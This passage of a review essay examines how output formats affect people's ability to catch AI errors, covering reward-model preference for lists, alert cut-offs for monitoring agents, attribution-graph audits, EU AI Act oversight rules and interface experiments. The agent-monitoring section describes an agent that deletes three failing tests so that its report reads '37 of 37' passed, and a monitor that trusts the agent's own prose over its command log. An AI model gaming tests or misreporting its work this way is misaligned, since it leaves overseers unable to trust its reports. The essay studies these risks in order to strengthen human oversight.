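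Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer planned and decomposed layouts but check reasoning better with simpler ones. Their results support this more clearly for the planned layout than for the decomposed one, whose smaller questions helped people find the error almost as well as plain steps did. Three people account for the difference in false alarms. The preference was not strong either, as the plan got 13 votes for most helpful overall and the plain steps got 11.

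Participants were partly right about what helped them. They most often chose plain steps as the easiest layout for detecting mistakes. For locating mistakes and thinking critically, they favoured the layout with smaller questions, which had the highest rate of false alarms. If this pattern is real, the danger is that structure makes people suspect sound reasoning, rather than trust reasoning that hasn't earned it.

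Two features of the design make the results harder to interpret. Lim and colleagues used a different prompt for each layout, so the solutions differed in wording and detail as well as arrangement. Participants also saw the same problem six times, so someone who had just read a correct version could spot a planted error by comparison. Reviewers usually can't do this, so the high detection rates probably wouldn't carry over to ordinary work.

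Lim and colleagues didn't test why the plan made errors harder to find. It may be because a plan mentions each quantity before the working uses it, so a reader who senses a mistake has to check more than one place. The template has the same problem, since it sets out a general method and then repeats it with the details filled in. Smaller questions keep each answer beside its question. This would explain why two of the more structured layouts did badly and the smaller questions did well.

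### Interactive graphs and coloured text

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that people liked a graph display and used it well. The researchers gave 125 students ten solutions to school maths problems and asked whether each was correct and, if not, which step was wrong. Each student saw the solutions as ordinary text or in one of three interactive displays.

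| Display | Judged the solution correctly | Found the faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% |

Nine of the ten solutions were wrong, so a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90% in the first column, higher than any group did. The second column is better evidence because students can't identify the wrong step just by assuming that a solution is wrong. Zhou and colleagues report the same overall test result for accuracy, error location and time, which looks like a copying mistake, but their separate comparisons with ordinary text still favour all three interactive displays.

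The three interactive displays didn't differ significantly from one another, so the study doesn't show that the graph's shape was responsible. Unlike the ordinary text, all three put the problem beside the solution, summarised the key quantities and gave each quantity its own colour, and any of these features could have helped.

Colour alone can have the opposite effect. *HoT* (2025) describes a method in which a model marks the facts it takes from a question, so that each fact has the same colour in the question and the answer. In the study, 63 students had up to two minutes to judge whether each answer was right. Some saw the colours, while the others saw the same words without them. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong.

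| Version | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without colours | 78.8% | 27.8% | 1.39 | −0.11 |
| With colours | 84.5% | 45.2% | 1.14 | −0.45 |

The colours made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, and slightly worse at telling them apart. This is close to what we would expect if the format gave the answers unearned authority. People also decided faster with the colours, taking 47 seconds on average instead of 62. With roughly thirty people in each group, the small rise in right answers accepted could be chance, but the rise in wrong answers accepted is harder to attribute to chance.

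The researchers argue that the colours would still improve overall accuracy in practice, because models are usually right. On these figures, that is true if the model is wrong less than about a quarter of the time. But with the colours, a reviewer whose job is to catch errors would miss 45 of every 100 instead of 28.

A likely reason is that the colours marked only where the facts came from. If a question is about a shop that sold 12 boxes of 8 pens, and the answer adds 12 and 8 instead of multiplying them, both numbers will still have the correct colours. The colours help readers check the source of the numbers, which was already clear, but not whether the calculation is right.

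Colours can also mark what a reader should doubt. Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, had 12 people answer questions about invented company documents using AI summaries. Some summaries contained claims that the documents contradicted or didn't support. People got 78.1% of the questions right with no highlighting, 84.4% when one colour marked suspect sentences, and 87.5% when one colour marked contradicted claims and another marked unsupported ones.

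Adding a written explanation of each warning left the score at 86.9%, although participants tended to rank the displays with more information as more useful. They also opened the documents less often with the explanations, about 9 times per 20 summaries instead of 12, but the evidence for that drop is weak. Kamei and colleagues caution that a larger study might still find a benefit from explanations.

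Warnings help only if they are mostly right. The software that produced these warnings classified 96.5% of sentences correctly. When the researchers reversed the labels on half of another set of summaries, people answered 78.6% of questions correctly for those summaries and 90.0% for the rest. The two halves used different questions, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap.

### When structure exposes an error and when it covers it

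The results of Wang and colleagues and of Lim and colleagues are easier to reconcile given that even the simpler format in each study was structured. One had headings and bullet points, and the other had separate steps. Together, the studies show that a graph can work better than organised text, and that adding a plan or a template can work worse than a list of steps. They don't show whether structure in general is good or bad.

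A structured format seems to help people find an error when the error changes something that the format displays. In a graph, a false deduction appears as a line between two boxes that shouldn't be connected, and a wrong answer to a smaller question appears directly below that question. The format hides an error when the display would look just as orderly without the error, as with the coloured numbers in a wrong sum.

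It also matters whether readers can check a claim where they find it. On verbal puzzles, they could compare a box with the sentence it came from, but on visual puzzles they first had to translate the box back into shapes. A plan followed by its working may create a similar difficulty because it splits one claim between two places.

Finally, the reasoning has to be hard enough to justify the extra work, and the reader has to be willing to do it. Asking people to name the faulty step may encourage that effort. The students in Zhou and colleagues' study had to name it and benefited from displays that included colour, while the students who saw coloured facts only had to say whether an answer was right. The studies differed in too many other ways to be sure this was the cause.

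For the hospital manager, these conditions separate mistakes in the AI's reasoning from mistakes in its reading of the letters. Suppose the AI reads the 400 letters and recommends more reception staff, with a graph to support the advice. In one box, it states that 180 letters complain about delay. In another, it states that most of those writers were upset because nobody told them how long they would wait, and a line leads from there to the recommendation. The manager may see at once that a screen showing waiting times could solve the same problem for less money. But if the AI misread 50 of the letters, the box with the count will look the same as if the count were right, and the manager will have to check the letters to find the error.

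## Where does human oversight of AI depend on formatted outputs, and what can go wrong?

The hospital manager can open the letters when a figure looks wrong, but many people who oversee AI can't check the underlying material as easily. People who rate chatbot answers see two blocks of text, supervisors of AI agents see a list of alerts, auditors who look inside a model see labelled diagrams, and officials who must approve automated recommendations may see little more than a score. The evidence that format distorts their work is strongest for ratings and much weaker for the others.

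### Rating answers for training

Companies train chatbots partly on people's choices. A rater reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. A second AI system, called a reward model, learns to predict such choices and gives any answer a score. The company then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

The record of each choice shows only which answer won. If a rater prefers a bulleted summary of the complaint letters to a paragraph, nobody can tell from the record whether the bullets were more accurate, easier to read or just more thorough-looking. The usual formula for training a reward model turns every choice into a difference in score, r:

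chance that raters prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 examples from a dataset behind many popular reward models. When one answer was laid out as a list and the other wasn't, people had chosen the list 65.5% of the time. A reward model reproduces that rate for two otherwise equally good answers by scoring the list ln(0.655 ÷ 0.345), or 0.64, higher. If getting the facts right adds 0.5, an inaccurate list scores 0.14 more than an accurate paragraph, and a chatbot can add bullet points far more easily than it can correct its facts.

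The people who chose the answers with lists may have done so because those answers were better. But a reward model trained on comparisons that lists often win can learn to score answers higher just for containing a list.

Training can then turn a mild preference into a strong one. Raters who favour lists 65.5% of the time still choose the paragraph about a third of the time. A reward model that adds 0.64 for a list ranks the list higher whenever the answers are otherwise equal, so training rewards the chatbot for using one every time.

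In *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), Zhang, Xiong and colleagues tested how little biased data it takes to make a reward model prefer lists. After they removed every example with lists from a training set, the resulting model had almost no preference, choosing the list in 51% of pairs that differed only in layout. They then added pairs in which the list always won. When these made up 0.14% of the data, at most about 100 pairs, the model chose the list 71.5% of the time, and at 0.7% it did so 77.5% of the time. Real raters are never this consistent, so the experiment measures how sensitive reward models are to biased data rather than how biased ordinary data makes them.

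Zhang and colleagues also used their reward models to train a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B. The chatbot already used plenty of bold text and lists, and it used more of both after training with any of the reward models. This was true even of the reward model trained without formatted examples, which still had a slight preference for bold text. Deleting formatted examples therefore doesn't reliably solve the problem.

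### Do people and AI raters like the same formats?

AI models now do much of the rating themselves, because they are cheaper and faster than people. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five of them pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, the simple code that produces headings, bold text and bullet points. An unbiased judge would have called every pair a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred markdown minus the share in which it preferred prose:

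| AI judge | Bias towards markdown |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 |

The order in which the answers appeared made almost no difference, with bias scores of 0.04 or less.

To test whether the AI judges preferred markdown just because it is easier to read, Soumik asked two people to judge 30 of the pairs. They preferred markdown 57% of the time on average. Four of the AI judges preferred it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs, while GPT-4o preferred it in 53%. Soumik concludes that the four judges are biased and aren't just responding to better readability.

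That is probably right for the judges near 97%. It is less certain for the judge at 73%, because with only 30 pairs the human rate could plausibly be between about 39% and 73%. That range doesn't account for how much the two annotators might differ from other people, and Soumik acknowledges that two is a small number. The judges are also older models, and newer ones may behave differently.

Bharadwaj and colleagues' results suggest that people like structure more than Soumik's two annotators did. The researchers rewrote answers to 100 questions with and without a list, and asked three people to compare each pair. AI raters chose the version with the list 89.5% of the time. The reward models among these raters disagreed with the majority of the three people in only about 15% of the pairs, so the people must have preferred most of the lists too. Reward models and people disagreed much more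 often, in over half of the pairs, when the difference was technical jargon, such as "hemodynamic homeostasis" in place of "healthy blood pressure".

*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) compared seven AI judges with the people who vote on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous chatbots. All seven differed significantly from the human voters in how much weight they gave to bold text, but none differed significantly in the weight they gave to the number of structural elements. People and AI raters may therefore respond similarly to layout but differently to emphasis. If so, replacing AI raters with people would leave much of the preference for lists in place.

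More recent reward models have the same problem. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five strong ones and found that they still had biases related to length and overconfidence, and a bias towards the styles of particular language models. Liu, Miao and colleagues (September 2026), in *BiasReducer*, tested another five on pairs in which the worse answer has the more attractive style. On average, they picked the better answer 52.5% of the time, barely above chance. On a second set, built from votes on Chatbot Arena, the average was about 33%, so they usually picked the worse answer with the more attractive style. Because both sets consist of cases where style and quality conflict, these figures are weak evidence of how often reward models err on ordinary answers.

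Raters aren't the only reason chatbots use bullet points so often. Chatbots first learn from enormous collections of text, and *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) points out that many of the well-written sources in them, such as software documentation and Stack Exchange, use markdown. A company that selects for quality will therefore also select for markdown without meaning to. Nobody has published a precise estimate of how much of the training text is in markdown.

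Whatever the cause, right and wrong answers alike reach the reviewer with neat headings and bullets. A careful layout once suggested that somebody had taken trouble over a document, but it is much weaker evidence of that when a chatbot produces it by default.

### When a model reads the tables

AI raters and monitors also have to weigh sources in different formats, and they don't always favor the more technical one. *Format as a Prior* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, most of them small, on 12,000 pairs of contradictory claims. Each claim came with its own evidence, presented as ordinary text, a table, a Wikipedia-style infobox, or a knowledge graph written out as linked facts. The study shuffled the order of the evidence and left out questions that a model could answer from memory.

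The models mentioned both sides in only 3% to 24% of cases when the two pieces of evidence were in different formats, and much more often when both were plain text. When they took one side, they tended to favour text and knowledge graphs over infoboxes and tables. They also favoured whichever table or graph had more entries, much as people agreed more with the unfair bar exam model when they were shown extra panels of irrelevant data.

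Another AI system, GPT-4o-mini, converted the evidence from text into the other formats. In a checked sample of 5% of the conversions, 98.7% kept the facts intact, so conversion errors can't explain much of the preference. Larger models in the Qwen3 family did no better than smaller ones, but the largest had 32 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the strongest models now in use.

### Watching agents through summaries and alerts

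An AI agent may take thousands of steps in a day, such as opening files, running programs and sending messages, far more than anyone can read. The person responsible for the agent usually sees a summary, a queue of alerts, or a list of actions ranked by risk score, and another model often produces these.

A ranked list depends on a cut-off, just as the hospital's count of complaints about delay did. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful, and a monitoring model scores each action from 0 to 100 for risk:

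| Cut-off | Harmful actions flagged | Harmless actions flagged | Share of alerts that are real | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 16 | 100 | 14% | 4 |
| 50 | 19 | 499 | 4% | 1 |

With the higher cut-off, the supervisor gets a short queue in which one alert in seven is real. The four missed actions don't appear anywhere, and the screen would look the same if there were none. Overlooking them is an error of omission that reading the alerts carefully can't prevent. With the lower cut-off, the supervisor has 518 alerts to review and may start dismissing them by habit. Whoever sets the cut-off chooses between these risks, usually before the supervisor sees anything.

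A summary can mislead without containing a false statement. An agent assigned to repair software might report that all 37 tests passed. If there were originally 40 tests and the agent deleted the three that failed, the report is accurate but the software is still broken. A green tick beside "37 of 37" makes a reader less likely to think of asking how many tests there were before.

The summary also depends on how the monitoring model weighs its sources, which may include the agent's own account in prose and a log of its commands in a table. If the monitor has the same preferences as the models in *Format as a Prior*, it will tend to believe the prose and leave out any contradiction between the two. That preference would be especially bad here, because the agent wrote the prose, while the log recorded what it did. A company could test for this by planting contradictions between accounts and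 logs, showing the monitor each log both as a table and as sentences, and counting how many summaries mention the contradiction in each format.

Studies of other systems suggest how human supervisors might respond to such displays. LinkQ's users tended to believe its wrong answers even though they could watch its steps. The call workers in Allegheny County caught many faulty risk scores, but they had the original records and earlier experience, and someone hired to supervise agents through a dashboard may have neither. These jobs are rather different from supervising agents, so the studies don't show how often a display causes an agent's supervisor to miss something.

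### Auditing a model's internals

Some auditors try to look past a model's outputs to the calculations that produce them. At any moment, a language model's internal state is a list of thousands of numbers, which means nothing to a person. A common tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks this list into *features*, only a few of which are active at once:

internal state = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + remainder

Each d is a fixed pattern the tool has learned, each a is how active that pattern is, and the remainder is whatever the features don't capture. A person or another model then reads the passages in which a feature is most active and gives the feature a label, such as "flattery". An *attribution graph* shows the features as boxes, with lines for the estimated influence of one on another, from the words of the question to the words of the answer.

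The auditor sees something like a wiring diagram. A thick line from a box labelled "flattery" to the answer makes it seem that the model praised the user's business plan to please them. But that interpretation depends on several choices somebody made when preparing the diagram.

The first thing that can go wrong is the label. Suppose the 20 passages that activate the feature most strongly all contain flattery, but most of the thousands that activate it weakly are ordinary thank-you notes. "Flattery" then describes the top 20 well but the feature as a whole badly. If the feature was only weakly active when the model answered the question about the business plan, "politeness" might be the better label.

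Researchers also usually leave the weaker lines out of the drawing, because a complete graph would have far too many to read. Suppose the influences on the answer add up to 10 units, and the graph shows only the four lines worth more than 1 unit each, which total 5.8. The other 4.2 units, spread over dozens of weak lines and the remainder, could include a different explanation. Researchers may also merge boxes that seem to belong together, which makes the graph easier to follow but requires another judgement.

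BiasReducer illustrates what it takes to justify a label. Liu, Miao and colleagues note that breaking a model's activity into sparse parts doesn't by itself determine which part represents which quality of an answer, so they assigned one part to each quality in advance. For length, they trained the part on natural differences in word count and on answers they deliberately lengthened or shortened. Rewriting an answer also tends to change other things, so they added a separate term to absorb whatever all the rewrites had in common. Without it, the part labelled "length" might partly have measured whether someone had rewritten the answer.

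They then tested the labels by reducing each reward model's dependence on the patterns associated with length, confidence and similar qualities, choosing which patterns to adjust for each set of questions. Combining several adjustments raised average accuracy on the first of the two tests from 52.5% to 60.8%. This is much better evidence than a plausible label, because the reward models' choices changed in the predicted direction. It still doesn't prove that the "length" pattern contains only length. Longer answers may also be more confident, and an adjustment that removed some of each could improve the score just as well.

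A feature can also pass such a test in one situation and fail it in another. In the logic stories that Mazzaccara and colleagues used, strengthening the features behind words like "might" corrected most of the model's overconfident sentences but almost none of its overconfident ratings. An auditor who saw a box labelled "uncertainty" in a graph of the sentence task could reasonably have expected it to control the ratings too.

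Auditors' expertise may not keep them from trusting formatted outputs too much. The data scientists whom Kaur and colleagues studied were also specialists, and they tended to trust their explanation tools too much. Those tools explained simpler models and date from before attribution graphs. Attribution graphs contain more judgements than the older charts, but researchers who use them are often more aware of the limits, so overtrust could be a bigger or smaller problem with the graphs.

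### Human review under the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require a human reviewer for *high-risk* systems, which include software that ranks job applicants. The reviewer might see a list of candidates with a score beside each name. The list doesn't show how the system weighed a gap in employment against a degree, or how little separates the tenth candidate from the eleventh.

According to the current text on the European Commission's website, the provider of a high-risk system must enable the people who oversee it "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output ("automation bias"). This applies in particular to systems that inform or recommend decisions for people to take. The provider must also enable overseers "to correctly interpret" the output, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available",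 to disregard or reverse it, and to stop the system. The design must include "appropriate human-machine interface tools".

These duties don't apply yet. Under the European Commission's timeline, they take effect on 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, including recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by their own safety rules. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, explains that lawmakers postponed the dates partly because the technical standards were late. A company that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. Companies therefore have little official guidance on what a suitable display looks like, and there is no record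 yet of how the article works in practice.

Awareness of automation bias, which the article calls for, may not be enough to prevent it. Li and colleagues warned LinkQ's users about mistakes, but users still trusted wrong answers. A provider could meet a narrow reading of the article with a training slide about automation bias, even if its screen encouraged that bias. The point about interpretation tools has a similar weakness, because the panels in the trust junk experiment would also look like tools for interpreting a model.

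The article can also be read more strictly. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points to its stated aim, which is to prevent or reduce risks, especially those that persist after a provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data quality. On that reading, the reviewer is there to catch errors that the other requirements failed to prevent. An inspector could test whether reviewers do so by planting wrong outputs among the right ones and counting how many they catch using their normal display.

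For systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces, the Act goes further and requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. It allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum where this requirement would be disproportionate under the law. Two reviewers help most when they make different mistakes. If each independently accepts 40% of false matches, both will accept only 16%. But if a persuasive display leads them to accept the same false matches, both will accept 40%, and the file will still show two approvals for each.

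### What a 14-point rise would mean

A simple calculation gives a sense of scale. If a reviewer checks N outputs, a share e of them are wrong, and a format raises over-reliance by Δ, then

extra errors accepted = N × e × Δ

Suppose a recruiter reviews 1,000 outputs and 100 of them are wrong. If a format raises over-reliance by 14 percentage points, the recruiter accepts 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.14 = 14 more errors. This increase is the same whatever the starting rate, so a recruiter who would have accepted 40 of the errors anyway now accepts 54.

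The 14 points come from a laboratory task in which Wang and colleagues' participants accepted more wrong answers to verbal puzzles when shown organised text than when shown a graph. The graph seemed to do worse on visual puzzles, so a company couldn't use the figure to predict the effect of its own display, or even which format would be worse.

With the coloured facts from the HoT experiment, reviewers would accept about 17 more errors instead of 14. The AI was wrong on a third of Wang and colleagues' puzzles but a tenth of the outputs here, and reviewers who rarely see an error may be less alert. They would then accept more errors in any format, but nobody knows whether the difference between formats would grow or shrink.

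### How often people check

These problems matter less if reviewers routinely check the basis for the outputs they see. Records of real conversations give a rough idea of how often ordinary users do this. Biswas and Lin used a language model to sort the users' replies in their collection of exchanges. In 28.7% of these replies, the user asked for evidence or confirmation (such as "Are you sure?") or disputed the answer. In the other 71.3%, the user carried on without visibly questioning it.

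Conversations varied widely around that average. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such replies, users questioned or disputed more than 70% of the answers. This group included 14.0% of conversations about technical problems and 5.2% of those about writing. People may check code more because they soon find out when it doesn't work, whereas errors in a summary of complaint letters are less obvious.

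The 28.7% could be too low as a measure of real checking because users who looked something up elsewhere and then carried on would count as having accepted the answer. It could be too high because asking a chatbot whether it is sure only returns the question to the system that made the claim. The sorting was also imperfect, since a human reviewer agreed with the model on 92% of the sampled replies it had marked as disputes, 89% of the requests for evidence and 81% of the acceptances. The users may not be typical either, because they had shared their conversations publicly or agreed to let researchers use them.

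Users can check an answer more easily if it gives its sources. In the records from Perplexity, a chatbot that searches the web, about 10% of answers contained wording that resembled a citation, but 40% of those had no link or source in the saved record. Some of the missing sources may have appeared on the user's screen without being saved.

Signs of authority didn't seem to stop people from questioning a chatbot's answers. After allowing for topic, model and answer length, Biswas and Lin found that users were slightly more likely to question or dispute an answer, rather than accept it, if it referred to research or experts. Answers with a web address also drew more questions and disputes. However, users may already have been more careful with the kinds of question that led the chatbot to mention research.

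Biswas and Lin recorded links, hedges and references to experts, but not whether an answer contained a table, chart or list, so we can't tell from their data whether those formats make people check less. The users in their data also weren't responsible for approving anything. A hospital could learn more from its own review software, which can record whether the manager opened any of the 400 letters before approving the 62%.

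## Which interface designs help reviewers catch more errors?

If the hospital finds that its manager approves figures without opening the letters, it can change what the screen shows or the order in which the manager works. Researchers have tried many such changes. Several make people more cautious, but a useful design must reduce acceptance of wrong outputs more than acceptance of right ones. Few designs have clearly done this, and links to good sources have some of the best evidence.

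### Links, explanations and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight hard factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictional assistant called Theta got half of them wrong. Its answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

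| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

People who saw only an answer accepted more wrong answers than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions most people get wrong, so the false answer usually sounded more plausible.

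Links reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points and raised acceptance of right ones by 6. Explanations raised acceptance of both. When people saw an explanation and links together, they accepted almost as many wrong answers as when they saw neither.

The links led to real and mostly accurate pages, so the result applies only to good sources. Of the 308 people, 189 never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong and had provided links, people who clicked still accepted its answer 63% of the time, compared with 76% for those who didn't click. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with.

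Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. For example, Theta answered yes to the question about Brazil, but its explanation put the country's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. People accepted the answer in 69.7% of the cases with a contradiction, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. The contradictions arose by chance, so those three questions may have differed from the others in other ways. Still, Kim and colleagues suggest that software could look for contradictions and highlight them. The hospital's system could, for example, flag a letter that the AI has counted under "delay" if the AI's summary of the letter mentions no wait.

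### Passages or a second opinion

Irons and colleagues compared three kinds of help for people checking an AI's answers about news articles. Each of the 162 participants got the full article, the three passages that best matched the answer's wording, or an explanation by a second AI. The researchers report overall acceptance and accuracy. Because 30% of the answers were wrong, we can work out how often people accepted each kind. If R is the share of right answers accepted and W the share of wrong ones, then

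acceptance = 0.7R + 0.3W  and  accuracy = 0.7R + 0.3(1 − W)

| Help provided | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c | Time per correct judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 91% | 26% | 1.97 | −0.35 | 46 seconds |
| Three passages | 84% | 19% | 1.87 | −0.07 | 33 seconds |
| AI explanation | 98% | 60% | 1.83 | −1.15 | 25 seconds |

The explanation made people far more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong (a much lower c), but left them about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones (a similar d′). We would expect this pattern if the explanation gave the answers unearned authority.

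The instructions may have contributed. Participants read that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but the researchers had asked that AI to justify the answers, although it sometimes objected to a wrong one anyway. People who saw its explanations rated their trust in the original AI at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 among those who had the article. But they didn't trust the explanations any more than the other group trusted the article.

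The passages made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they replaced the AI explanation, but not when they replaced the full article. Compared with the explanation, they lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 40 points and of right ones by only 14. Compared with the full article, they saved time but lowered acceptance of right and wrong answers by about 7 points each.

The form of help mattered most for answers that drew on several parts of an article, such as its main finding, and made little difference for simple facts, such as where a study took place. A summary of 400 complaint letters is more like a main finding, so a hospital should be especially wary of adding a second AI that explains why the first one is right.

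### Matching claims to evidence

Software can also match evidence to an answer without judging the answer as a whole. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built a system that splits an AI's answer and its source papers into separate claims. It links the claims that match, marks unsupported claims in the answer, and lists claims in the papers that the answer leaves out.

They tested it with 26 researchers at NASA, who edited two AI-written drafts about Mars exploration. Each person used PaperTrail for one draft and ordinary highlighted citations for the other. Average trust in the AI was 3.68 out of 7 with PaperTrail and 4.22 with citations, a statistically significant difference. The researchers measured reliance by how little of the draft people changed:

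reliance = 1 − (word changes ÷ words in the longer version)

PaperTrail made people say they trusted the AI less, but it didn't measurably change how much of the AI's text they kept. On a scale where an untouched draft scores 1, the averages were 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with citations, a difference that could easily be chance.

This measure can't show whether PaperTrail helped people catch errors, because reviewers should leave correct sentences alone. Checking was also hard because participants had about 20 minutes per draft and the software was slow. More than half mentioned the time limit, and one wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". A longer trial with planted errors might give a different result.

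### Marking the doubtful parts

Interfaces can also show how unsure the AI is. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions along with an AI's answers, four of which were right. One group saw no display of uncertainty. The others saw uncertainty shown as a single bar for the whole answer, a graph with a figure for each argument, or red shading on individual words.

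| Display of uncertainty | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% |
| Bar for the whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% |
| Graph of arguments | 82.0% | 51.9% |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% |

None of the displays passed the test. Shading words to draw attention to doubt raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers by about 6 points, possibly because people took the unshaded words as safe. The shading also measured how likely the model had been to choose each word, not whether the claim was true. If "about" and "roughly" are similarly likely, the chosen word will be shaded even in a sound sentence, while a false claim in a familiar phrase may have no shading.

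The graph hardly changed how often people accepted answers, but people who saw it checked outside sources less often. They opened a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who were shown no uncertainty information, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. One participant saw no need to check because the AI had summarised the key information. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the graph may have let people judge an answer's reliability without outside help. But people who saw it were no better at rejecting wrong answers.

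Each display used a different picture and a different way of estimating uncertainty, so the experiment can't separate the effect of detail from that of format. The researchers also didn't adjust the model's estimates, although models are often confident when they are wrong. Kamei and colleagues had more encouraging results with highlighting software that was right about nearly every sentence.

Even an uninformative confidence label can change how accurate people think an answer is. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American adults one screenshot each of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. Some screenshots carried a sign of high or low confidence, assigned regardless of whether the answer was correct. On a five-point accuracy scale, people rated high-confidence answers 3.77 and low-confidence ones 3.62. They also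 rated correct answers 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62, so the signs affected their ratings as much as correctness did.

People trusted the chatbot slightly less when it displayed "85%" or "30%" than when it displayed a "high" or "low" label, so percentages didn't seem more authoritative than words. Participants only rated their trust and didn't have to decide whether to follow the answer.

### Warnings

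The easiest safeguard to add is a sentence telling people to check. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared such a disclaimer with two other designs in an experiment with 400 participants. Everyone answered two hard questions from the law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. One group saw the plain advice, one saw it with the disclaimer, and one saw it with uncertain words highlighted. The fourth group saw an *implicit answer*, which gave the AI's argument or working but left them to reach the conclusion themselves.

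The main measure was a ratio:

share of right advice adopted ÷ share of wrong advice adopted

This ratio can improve just because reviewers become warier. For the hospital reviewer whose acceptance rate fell from 90% to 70% for right outputs and from 60% to 40% for wrong ones, the ratio would rise from 1.5 to 1.75, even though their d′ fell. We therefore have to look at both acceptance rates.

On the law school questions, the disclaimer led people to adopt more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice. It was the only design that significantly improved the ratio between the two compared with plain advice. Highlighting and implicit answers helped people resist wrong advice, but also seemed to make them follow right advice less often. On the jars, no design improved the ratio. None of the three designs significantly improved people's final answers on either task.

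The disclaimer passed the test on two questions in a ten-minute experiment. Bo and colleagues doubt that the effect would last, because people learn to ignore a warning that is always there. However, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed 18 studies in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one of those studies, telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how far they followed its diagnoses.

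Specific warnings look more promising. In another study that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, describing where an AI tended to fail helped people find errors and rely on it appropriately in three subject areas. For the hospital manager, "this system often misses complaints in polite letters" would probably be more useful than "AI can make mistakes", because it would help the manager choose which letters to open. But nobody can write such a warning until someone has measured the system's errors.

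### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A hospital could also ask the manager to read some letters and write down a view before seeing the AI's figure. Psychologists call this a *cognitive forcing function* because it makes people think before they can defer to the AI. Other versions delay the AI's answer or show it only on request.

Early results were encouraging for designs that ask reviewers to judge before seeing the AI's answer. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that people who judged first over-relied on the AI less than people who saw its answer and an explanation straight away. In a separate study, veterinary radiologists who judged first agreed with the AI less often. But few studies had compared the two orders directly, and it was unclear whether the effect of judging first depended on whether the AI's answer came with an explanation.

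Spillner and colleagues varied the order and the explanations separately in their study of university dropouts. Of the 298 participants, 146 predicted each student's outcome before seeing the AI's prediction, and the rest saw it immediately. Judging first multiplied the odds of accepting a wrong prediction by about 1.6, with or without explanations. If 40% of people would otherwise accept a wrong prediction, judging first would raise that share to about 51%. Overall agreement with the AI rose less, and that rise could be due to chance.

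This is surprising, since people usually defend a choice they have already made. Spillner and colleagues suggest that participants who had put effort into a first answer became more open to the AI's answer. People may also take the AI's answer as independent confirmation when it contains the same mistake as their own.

The experiment had only four wrong predictions and nothing was at stake for the participants, so it doesn't show that judging first generally does harm. But it does mean a hospital should test the procedure before relying on it. Recording a first answer is still useful for research because it lets researchers measure how often reviewers change their minds. Spillner and colleagues suggest using the procedure for this during development, and say that showing the AI's answer immediately may suit everyday use better.

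### Showing that the answer could have been different

Most of these experiments used questions with one correct answer. To check an interpretation, a reviewer also needs to know which other answers were reasonable and why the system gave this one instead.

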